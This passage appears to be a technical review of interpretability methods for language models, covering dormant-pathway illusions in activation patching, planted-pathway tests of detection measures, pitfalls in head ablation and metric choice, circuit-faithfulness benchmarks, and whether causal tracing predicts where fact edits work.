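h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

A toy network turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x), then outputs twice the second number plus the third, so the output is x. The first number doesn't affect the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always 0. Only the third carries x to the output.

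Nevertheless, a patch along (1, 1, 0)/√2 can change the output from x to x′ without changing the third number. If x is 1 and x′ is 5, the patch changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch uses the difference between the prompts in the first number, which the output ignores, to change the second number, which is normally dormant.

Makelov and colleagues looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the indirect object identification task. They applied distributed alignment search to the 3,072 values inside the layer 8 feedforward layer, looking for a direction that signals whether the repeated name comes first or second. Earlier work had found no significant contribution from this layer. They also searched the residual stream after layer 8, which is known to carry that signal.

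| What the patch exchanged | Fall in logit difference | Model switched to the other name |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer: all values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feedforward layer: one direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, without the part that the next matrix ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Residual stream: all values | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream: one direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, without the part that the name movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

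(A fall of 100% would leave the model with no average preference between the names.)

The feedforward direction loses most of its effect without the ignored part, while the residual-stream direction keeps nearly all of it. Exchanging all the feedforward values doesn't produce the effect either, because it also sets the dormant part to an ordinary value. The researchers even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices. Finding a direction that has an effect therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned to carry the signal.

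The same pattern appeared for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the ignored part of that direction or exchanging the whole activation eliminated the effect. The paper also connects these patches to Meng and colleagues' method of editing a fact with a small change to one feedforward matrix. Such an edit can work through a dormant pathway, so its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact.

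### How convincing the dormant-pathway evidence is

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Several of them had helped develop distributed alignment search. They don't dispute the main measurements, and their own searches succeeded about 4% of the time in the feedforward activations and 70% in the residual stream. They argue more generally that ordinary states also vary in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a correct direction will often include a component that has no effect.

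They argue that testing directions by removing this part would therefore reject good ones. In the toy network, (0, 0, 1) is the direction that carries x. Removing its ignored part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this remainder changes the output from 1 to only 1.8, while patching with the full direction changes it to 5.

But this result depends on leaving the remainder shorter than length 1. The patch formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the direction look worse, which is a mistake.

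But the corrected calculation also gives 5 for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so it doesn't show that the test works. The toy network has a single output, so only one direction in its state matters, and every remainder points along it. The test can be more informative in GPT-2 small, where the matrix has 768 outputs.

Wu and colleagues' objections to the evidence from real models are stronger. They regard a success rate of 4.2% as a failure to find anything, since the model solves over 90% of the prompts. They also point out that the logit measure can exaggerate small changes. If the right name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves.

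The actual case is far from that example. A 46.7% fall from the average logit difference lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to roughly 6.5 to 1. This is a substantial effect for one component, as Makelov and colleagues argue, but it wouldn't have misled a researcher who required the answer to change.

Wu and colleagues object that each search in the factual recall experiments used a single pair of prompts, and that nobody tested the resulting direction on other prompts. We learn little about how the model recalls facts from a direction that only produces the other prompt's answer. This is a good reason to distrust such searches, but it also supports the warning that a successful patch along a direction found by search is weak evidence by itself.

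Researchers continued to disagree about how common dormant pathways are. Makelov and colleagues expect a misleading direction in every feedforward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. Wu and colleagues think the evidence that this happens in real models is weak.

### Planting pathways to get true labels

In an ordinary model, nobody knows for certain which successful patches use the wrong pathway, so Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways of their own in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They used GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two tasks were choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

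Each planted unit outputs

max(0, u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later feedforward layer and u is a fixed direction. They set b above the largest value of u · x on any of the task's prompts, so the unit is silent on all of them and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention that pushes x further along u activates it. Each configuration had 24 such units, of one of four types:

- silent: new units that directly favour certain tokens
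- hijacked: units that drive one existing neuron
- distributed: units that drive 64 existing neurons
- in-range: units that drive 128 neurons but keep each within its ordinary range, so that only the combination is unusual

Liu and Chen labelled each intervention by running it with the planted units on and again with them off. An intervention succeeds if the model gives the answer that fits the other prompt. If turning the units off changes the answer back, the success came from the wrong pathway. They ran 1,405,500 interventions across 928 configurations, including swaps of the whole residual stream at one position, mean-difference patches and directions found by search.

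### Distance from ordinary states is a poor guide

They then tested how well various measures pick out the wrong-pathway successes, scoring each measure by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the measure ranks a random wrong-pathway success above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Nearest-neighbour distance is the distance from the altered state to the closest ordinary one. Local-PCA distance is the distance from the altered state to a flat surface fitted through nearby ordinary states. Mahalanobis distance, which Nadaf's library uses, gives more weight to departures in directions where ordinary states vary little. Grant and colleagues isolate the unusual part of the altered state, add it to ordinary states and measure how the model's answers change.

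| Measure | AUROC, silent, hijacked and distributed | AUROC, in-range |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Local-PCA distance | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' procedure | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| Clamping later neurons | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projecting later layers, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

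(Each range covers the averages for the different models, tasks and pathway types.)

Nearest-neighbour and local-PCA distance never scored above 0.62. On the task with "he" and "she", they scored below chance in every model, so the wrong-pathway successes were often closer to ordinary states than the genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small shift in the state change the answer, while a genuine success often needs a larger shift. This difference may partly reflect how strong they made the pathways.

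When tested on all interventions, including failures, local-PCA distance was better at identifying those in which the planted units supplied most of the answer's lead, with scores of 0.53 to 0.84. It is therefore least useful for the successful patches that a researcher would cite as evidence.

### Clamping later neurons

Liu and Chen's own test looks at what happens after the intervention. For each later feedforward neuron at the last position, they record its range on ordinary prompts that lead to the same answer, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end. They then repeat the intervention while forcing every neuron to stay within its range, and calculate

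score = lead lost by clamping / typical lead on ordinary prompts

The lead is the logit difference in favour of the model's answer. The score is 0 if clamping doesn't reduce the lead. If the lead falls from 4 to 1 and the typical lead is 3, the score is 1. A change that doesn't affect later layers' outputs scores 0, however far it moves the state from ordinary states.

The test works well when single neurons leave their ordinary ranges, but the silent pathways make it look better than it is. Clamping turns the silent units off, which is nearly the same operation that produced the labels, so Liu and Chen treat such results as sanity checks.

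On in-range pathways, clamping scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models, because every neuron already stays within its range. Liu and Chen then tried projecting each later layer's activity onto a surface fitted through 30 similar ordinary examples before clamping it. This raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in both Pythia models and on "is" or "are" in Qwen, but to only 0.48 on "he" or "she" in Qwen. No available test reliably detects in-range pathways.

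The exact scores are also somewhat unstable. In a repeat of one GPT-2 configuration on a different graphics processor, the number of wrong-pathway successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the clamping test's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Searches find the planted pathways

Liu and Chen ran distributed alignment search on models with silent, hijacked or distributed pathways. The share of the search's successes that depended mostly on those pathways was 81% to 100% on the "he" or "she" task and 0.2% to 76% on the "is" or "are" task. The search optimises for the predicted answer, so it will use a hidden pathway if that is easier than the model's own mechanism.

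In GPT-2, they added a penalty for unusual activity in later layers. On "he" or "she", this cut the share of successes that depended mostly on the planted pathways from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the overall success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was much less effective when they barred the search from using the directions that carry the genuine signal. The restricted search succeeded less often, but 92–100% of its successes still depended mostly on the planted pathways.

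### How often this happens in unmodified models

Planted pathways show what a test can detect, but not how common such pathways are. Liu and Chen therefore applied the clamping test to four models without planted pathways, and added the indirect object identification task in three of them. They counted the successes that scored above 1, which means that clamping removed more than a typical lead.

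| Intervention in unmodified models | Successes with a score above 1 |
|---|---|
| Whole residual stream at one position | 0.0% in every model and task |
| Mean difference | at most 0.2% |
| Searched-for direction | at most 0.8% |
| Restricted search, Pythia-6.9B | 0 of 2,232 |
| Restricted search, Qwen2.5-7B, "is" or "are" | 49 of 154 |
| Restricted search, Qwen2.5-7B, "he" or "she" | 10 of 71 |

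The restricted searches in the table exclude the direction that an ordinary search had found and the directions in which the states vary most. (The Qwen figures are for excluding one such direction of greatest variation. With four excluded, they are 47 of 155 and 8 of 69.)

Only the restricted search in Qwen produced more than isolated cases, with about 30% of its successes on "is" or "are" over the threshold. All of these came from interventions at the last token and involved normally active neurons that went outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because they have no true labels for an unmodified model. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence if later layers compensate for it, as in self-repair.

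The low figures elsewhere suggest that pathways in which single neurons behave unusually are uncommon there, since the same threshold caught 80% to 94% of the wrong-pathway successes in models with planted pathways of this kind. But it caught at most 2.6% of the in-range ones, so in-range pathways could be common without showing up in the table. The test would also miss a pathway through attention, because it covers only feedforward neurons. It checks those only at the last position and, in the two largest models, only in every second layer.

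These results don't automatically apply to ablating one component. Exchanging the whole residual stream at one position keeps the values there consistent with each other, whereas replacing one head's output leaves the rest of the stream in place, so the values can conflict more. The dormant-pathway effect came from patching directions that a search had picked out, and exchanging the whole feedforward activation didn't reproduce it.

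The risk from fixed vectors in relational tasks depends on how much of the model remains after the insertion. Merullo and colleagues' vector for capitals may have conflicted with the rest of the model's state in layers and prompts other than those it came from. But it replaced every feedforward output in the last six layers, so only later attention heads could have produced a right answer from such a conflict. A function vector added at layer 9 of GPT-J leaves 18 later layers intact, so a hidden feedforward pathway remains possible.

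## What to check before calling a component responsible

"This component is responsible for the answer" can mean at least four things. Each claim in the table needs the evidence beside it and the evidence for every claim above it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Replacing the component changes the answer | A replacement that affects only this component, and a metric with room to move |
| The change is larger than for comparable components | The same replacement in random components and in others from the same layer, on prompts that played no part in the selection |
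| The component matters for this task in particular | The same replacement on other tasks that the model can do |
| The component performs a stated computation, such as turning a country into its capital | Predictions about how its effect depends on the input, tested on new subjects and formats |

The order follows Huang (2026), *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* Huang's ladder starts lower, with correlation and with information that a researcher can decode from a component, neither of which requires an intervention. To test how far up the ladder an ordinary experiment gets, Huang zeroed each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads in turn. Each prompt was four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the model had to add the fourth.

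### Removing one head and not a slice of all of them

GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, and each produces 64 numbers. The model puts these side by side and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by one matrix, the output projection, so each of the 768 numbers in the result can contain contributions from all 12 heads. To remove one head, a researcher has to zero its 64 numbers before the multiplication. Zeroing 64 numbers afterwards removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's contribution in place.

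Suppose two heads output one number each, z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 2, and the projection returns (z₁ + z₂, z₁ − z₂) = (3, −1). Removing the first head by setting z₁ to 0 gives (2, −2). Zeroing the first number of the projection's result instead gives (0, −1), which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

Huang found this mistake in existing code. On the copying task, the incorrectly measured effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two lists of the five most important heads shared no heads. In DistilGPT2, a related model with six layers, the correlation was 0.001 and the lists again shared no heads. We don't know how many published rankings contain the same error.

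A short test can catch this problem. Huang's code checks that the intervention zeroes only the intended slice of the projection's input, leaves the other slices unchanged, and has no effect once switched off. Experiments that overwrite a whole layer's output, such as the one with capitals, don't have this problem.

### Metrics with no room to move

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly and 0.0% of a set of simple sums. Since it got none of the sums right, no ablation can lower its accuracy on them. Its accuracy on the copying prompts can fall, but only if the ablation changes the top token.

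Log-probability still changes in both cases. On the copying prompts it averaged −0.83, a typical probability of 44% for the right word. Removing one of the five most important heads lowered it by 0.412 on average, which would reduce 44% to about 29%. The right word can easily remain the top token at 29%, so accuracy might not change.

No metric is safe everywhere, though. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways in which the common ones mislead:

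- Log-probability hardly rises any further once the right answer is well ahead. It also can't distinguish a component that favours one name from a component that favours all names.
- Probability depends heavily on the starting point. Adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.
- Logit difference can improve when a patch merely damages the model. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer, so general damage reduces the wrong answer's lead.

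They recommend calculating several metrics, since this takes little extra compute once the model has run, and they trust logit difference most when the metrics disagree. Checking each answer's log-probability separately shows whether the correct answer became more likely or the incorrect one became less likely.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads for indirect object identification. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompt by swapping a name, the right name's average probability fell to 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by at most another 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. They detected only one of the two heads using probability, but both using logit difference. When the corrupted prompt had three unrelated names,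 the right name's probability was 0.0005, and they detected neither head using probability.

### Comparison with other heads and other tasks

Huang used 100 copying prompts to select the five heads and measured their effects on 100 other prompts. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer as the selected set.

| Heads | Average loss in log-probability per head | Middle 90% of draws |
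|---|---|---|
| Selected five | 0.412 | – |
| Random five | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Five others from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

(Huang removed the heads one at a time, so 0.412 is the average for a single head and not the cost of removing all five.)

If k of B random draws do at least as well as the selected heads, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). Here, none of the 1,000 draws did as well, so p is 1/1,001, the smallest value possible with that many draws.

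Beating random heads on new prompts is an easier test than it seems. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the prompts (correlation 0.974), so the top five from one half were almost certain to beat random heads on the other. The comparison shows that the selection was not a fluke of the first 100 prompts. But any model whose heads differ consistently in importance would pass, whatever the heads do. The new prompts also followed the same pattern and used the same pool of words as the first 100.

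To test whether the heads matter for copying in particular, Huang subtracted their effect on the sums from their effect on copying. The difference was 0.139 for the selected heads and 0.011 for random ones, with a p-value of 0.078. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, which Huang had committed in advance to reporting, the difference shrank to 0.056 and the p-value rose to 0.274. In the first run, removing a selected head must have had an effect of about 0.27 on the sums, or two thirds of its effect on copying. So the heads matter, but we can't say that they matter for copying in particular.

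Their position also suggests general damage. Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they can't be induction heads, which rely on the output of a head in an earlier layer. In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the selected heads passed the specificity test, with a difference of 0.492 and a p-value of 0.001.

The sums are a poor control task, however, because the model gives the right sum a typical probability of about 0.06%, so a further drop doesn't show that it lost an ability. A task that the model performs fairly well would be a better control. Huang also tested only two small, closely related models and used only zero ablation. With mean ablation, Huang might well have selected different heads.

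### How the set-up changes the ranking

A patch finds only components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of patching "The Colosseum is in" with outputs from other prompts. Outputs from "The Louvre is in" show where the model handles the landmark, while outputs from an Italian version of the sentence show where it handles the language. Patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" shows where it determines which fact about the landmark to give. In a relational task, changing the subject may therefore miss a component that only signals "the answer is a country", and finding it may require changing the relation.

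Even within one task, the choice of which word to corrupt can change the results. For indirect object identification, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the three name movers when they corrupted the second mention of the repeated name. When they corrupted the first mention and the other name, they found all three with almost every technique.

The choice of metric can change where a model appears to recall a fact. In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda summed the effects of restoring feedforward outputs at the subject's last token and divided this by the sum for its middle tokens.

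| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Different subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Random noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

Causal tracing used noise and probability, and located recall at the last token. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens come out ahead.

The number of layers replaced together also affects the result. Causal tracing often restores several neighbouring layers at once, and Zhang and Nanda compared this with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of restoring them together was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak of the summed effects. The layers may do something together that none does alone, or the wider window may keep corrupted information out. Either way, the result applies to the whole window rather than to the layer at its centre, and Zhang and Nanda advise trying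 single layers first.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much the choice of ablation method can change a published result. The researchers who identified the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small mean-ablated everything outside the circuit and found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with other reasonable settings. Ablating connections between components instead of whole components raised the score. Replacing activations with resampled ones instead of means lowered it, as did ablating at every token position. Some combinations of settings gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%.

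A circuit's score even depends on whether you average the logit differences before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 1 and 9, and the circuit's are 2 and 6. Averaging first gives 4/5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (200% + 67%)/2, or about 133%. Miller and colleagues also found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores for the real circuit. Scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the average can be good even when the circuit fails on many prompts.

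Miller and colleagues argue that no ablation setting is simply the right one. Their example is a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what share of the characters so far are the letter x. One of its connections supplies only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information, so the connection counts as part of the circuit, but resampling replaces it with an identical copy, so the connection doesn't count. Both answers are correct, but they apply to different tasks, and only the zero-ablation task includes working out the position. Three automatic search methods recovered the circuit perfectly once the circuit they were scored against was defined using the same kind of ablation as the search.

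A claim that a component belongs to the circuit for capitals is incomplete unless it specifies the ablation, the metric and the prompts. Zero ablation may be appropriate if the circuit should include whatever makes the model answer with a city. If the circuit should include only what selects the right city, it is better to replace the component's output with its average over other questions about capitals.

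### Benchmarks for localisation methods

Since results depend on so many choices, it helps to compare methods under fixed conditions. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, fix the prompts, the altered prompts and the metrics for four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question. To score a circuit, they patch everything outside it with outputs from the altered prompt and calculate

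faithfulness = (circuit − everything patched) / (full model − everything patched)

where each term is a logit difference. They repeat this for circuits containing between 0.1% and 100% of the model's connections, so a method can't gain from a lucky choice of size.

They then calculate two scores from the curve of faithfulness against size. The first is the area under the curve, which is higher when the circuit includes components that help. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which grows with any departure from the full model. If a circuit leaves out the heads that make the right answer less likely, its faithfulness might be 1.3. That improves the first score and worsens the second, so a researcher has to decide whether to look for only the components that support the answer or for all those that affect it.

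Attribution methods and mask optimisation did best at finding circuits. Attribution methods estimate the effect of a patch from gradients, which avoids running the model again for every component. Mask optimisation uses gradient descent to learn which connections to keep. Distributed alignment search did best in a second track, where methods had to locate a variable inside a hidden state. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than the state's ordinary coordinates.

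Researchers improved on these results later that year. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects worked particularly well for circuits. For variables, non-linear methods improved results substantially. We should be more careful with the second result, because a more flexible search may also more easily exploit pathways the model doesn't normally use.

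A high score shows that a method predicts the effects of patching on the benchmark's own pairs of prompts. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the altered prompt largely defines the task, so the ranking of methods could change with a different set of pairs. They partly address this by training one model to contain a known circuit, whose connections they can check directly.

In their measurements, GPT-2 small answered 92% of the indirect object prompts correctly, but 0% of the additions, 10% of the subtractions and 3% to 6% of the multiple-choice questions. Much of what we know about ablation comes from this model, but it has almost no ability on most of these tasks, so there is little for ablation to locate.

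### Whether the located component is the right place to edit

If a layer is responsible for recalling a fact, we might expect it to be the best layer to change to make the model answer differently. Meng and colleagues used this reasoning to choose the layers for ROME, their method of editing a fact by changing one feedforward matrix.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts how well an edit will work, using 652 facts that GPT-J knows. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, used the editing method ROME at nine different layers to insert a false answer, and measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the false answer's probability that the edit achieved. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success. Adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer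 6, ROME's default in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful where tracing found a larger effect, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

Another ceiling effect may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. ROME achieved over 96% on average at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held when Hase and colleagues scored rephrased prompts and similar subjects instead. They also tried four editing methods on five versions of the problem, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

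Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing measures where information about the answer is present during a run, which may not be the best place to change that information. Hase and colleagues don't conclude that the method is wrong.

If editing almost any layer can change the answer, then a successful edit to the located component is very weak evidence that the component is responsible. Researchers often use such edits to confirm a localisation.

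#### Subject and relation point to different places

Causal tracing normally adds noise to the words for a fact's subject. *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2024) added it to the words for the relation instead, using 1,207 facts. The largest effects moved to higher feedforward layers and to attention layers in the middle and upper parts of the model. We should expect this if a patch traces only the difference between two prompts, but it means that "where is this fact stored?" has no single answer.

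Edits also transferred unevenly between the entity and the relation. When Wei and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2 XL through the relation, the edits succeeded on 99.99% of relation tests but only 27.92% of entity tests. Edits through the entity succeeded on 99.93% of entity tests and 96.12% of relation tests. They don't report scores for the unedited model, so it is hard to tell how much of the 96.12% comes from the edit.

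In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) also added noise to the relation and found the largest effects at its last token, in layers up to the middle-late part of the model. In GPT-2 XL, restoring an output there raised the right answer's probability by 2.23 percentage points on average, compared with at most 0.06 at any other token. But this was also the last token of the prompt, where all information has to arrive before the model can answer, so a large effect doesn't necessarily mean the relation is processed there.

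Liu and colleagues' editing results are more useful because they concern side effects. When ROME changes the footballer Marco Reus's citizenship to British, the edited model also gives British answers to questions about his wife and other unrelated facts. ROME edits at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the relation, so the change affects every question about him. Editing at the relation's last token avoids this, but the change then spreads to other people's citizenship. Liu and colleagues therefore added a constraint that separates the edited subject from similar ones. Their method scored over 30% better than earlier ones at leaving the subject's other facts unchanged.

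The location of an edit may therefore matter more for its side effects than for whether it works. Hase and colleagues tested for side effects on similar subjects, but not on other facts about the same subject.

#### Localisation for steering

Patching results can be a better guide to where to intervene when the researcher changes outputs rather than weights. In *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models of 10 to 14 billion parameters refuse requests, flatter users less, or write in verse. For verse, they patched each attention head's output from a prompt asking for verse into one asking for prose, and measured how much more likely a whole verse response became. They then steered the heads with the largest effects. When they steered only a small share of the heads, this worked better than steering random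 heads or heads chosen because a classifier could detect the concept in their outputs.

This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues chose heads by changing their outputs and then steered by changing the same outputs, whereas causal tracing and ROME are quite different from each other. Tracing best predicted the results of the version of editing most similar to it, which added noise to the subject and used the true answer as the target. Localisation seems to predict the results of interventions that resemble the one used to find the component, but we shouldn't assume that it predicts the results of others.

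### A protocol for a relational task

Suppose someone claims that a feedforward output recorded on a question about Poland makes a model name the capital of any country. The steps below would test that claim, and most of them also apply to attention heads and function vectors.

1. Keep only countries whose capital the model names correctly when asked in the ordinary way.

2. Set half of the countries aside. Use the other half, including Poland, to choose the layers, the strength and the prompts for recording the vector. For a many-to-one relation, divide the answers as well as the subjects. If Austria is in one half and Germany in the other, a vector that simply favours "German" will seem to work on new subjects.

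3. Insert the vector, then repeat the run with each of the controls below, in the same layers and at the same positions.

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the capital vector does better |
|---|---|
| Plain removal, with zeros and with the average output | Deleting the layer's own output is enough |
| Random vectors of equal length | Any change of this size is enough |
| The same layer's output on an unrelated prompt | Restoring the layer's usual output is enough |
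| A vector for another relation, such as country to currency | Any question about a country is enough |
| A vector for country to largest city | Favouring cities is enough |

Random vectors are the weakest of these controls. In a stream with a thousand coordinates, a random vector is almost at right angles to any direction that matters, so it may do little even when many recorded vectors would work. Reaching a p-value of 0.05 with the formula above takes at least 19 random vectors. The last control requires countries whose capital isn't their largest city.

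4. Report the right capital's log-probability, its lead over the country and its lead over other capitals, along with accuracy. A vector that only favours capitals in general will increase the lead over the country but not the lead over other capitals.

5. Test separately whether the model normally needs the component. Replace its output with an average on ordinary questions about capitals, and on questions about another relation that the model answers about equally well. A model has only one feedforward layer at each depth, so the comparable components are the feedforward layers nearby. State which prompts went into the average.

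6. Change the format. Ask the question in another language, as multiple choice, and with the relation before the subject. As the results for function vectors showed, success in one format doesn't establish a general "capital of".

7. Repeat the successful insertions with later neurons held within their ordinary ranges. If the right answers disappear, the vector may work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use, though their survival doesn't rule one out.
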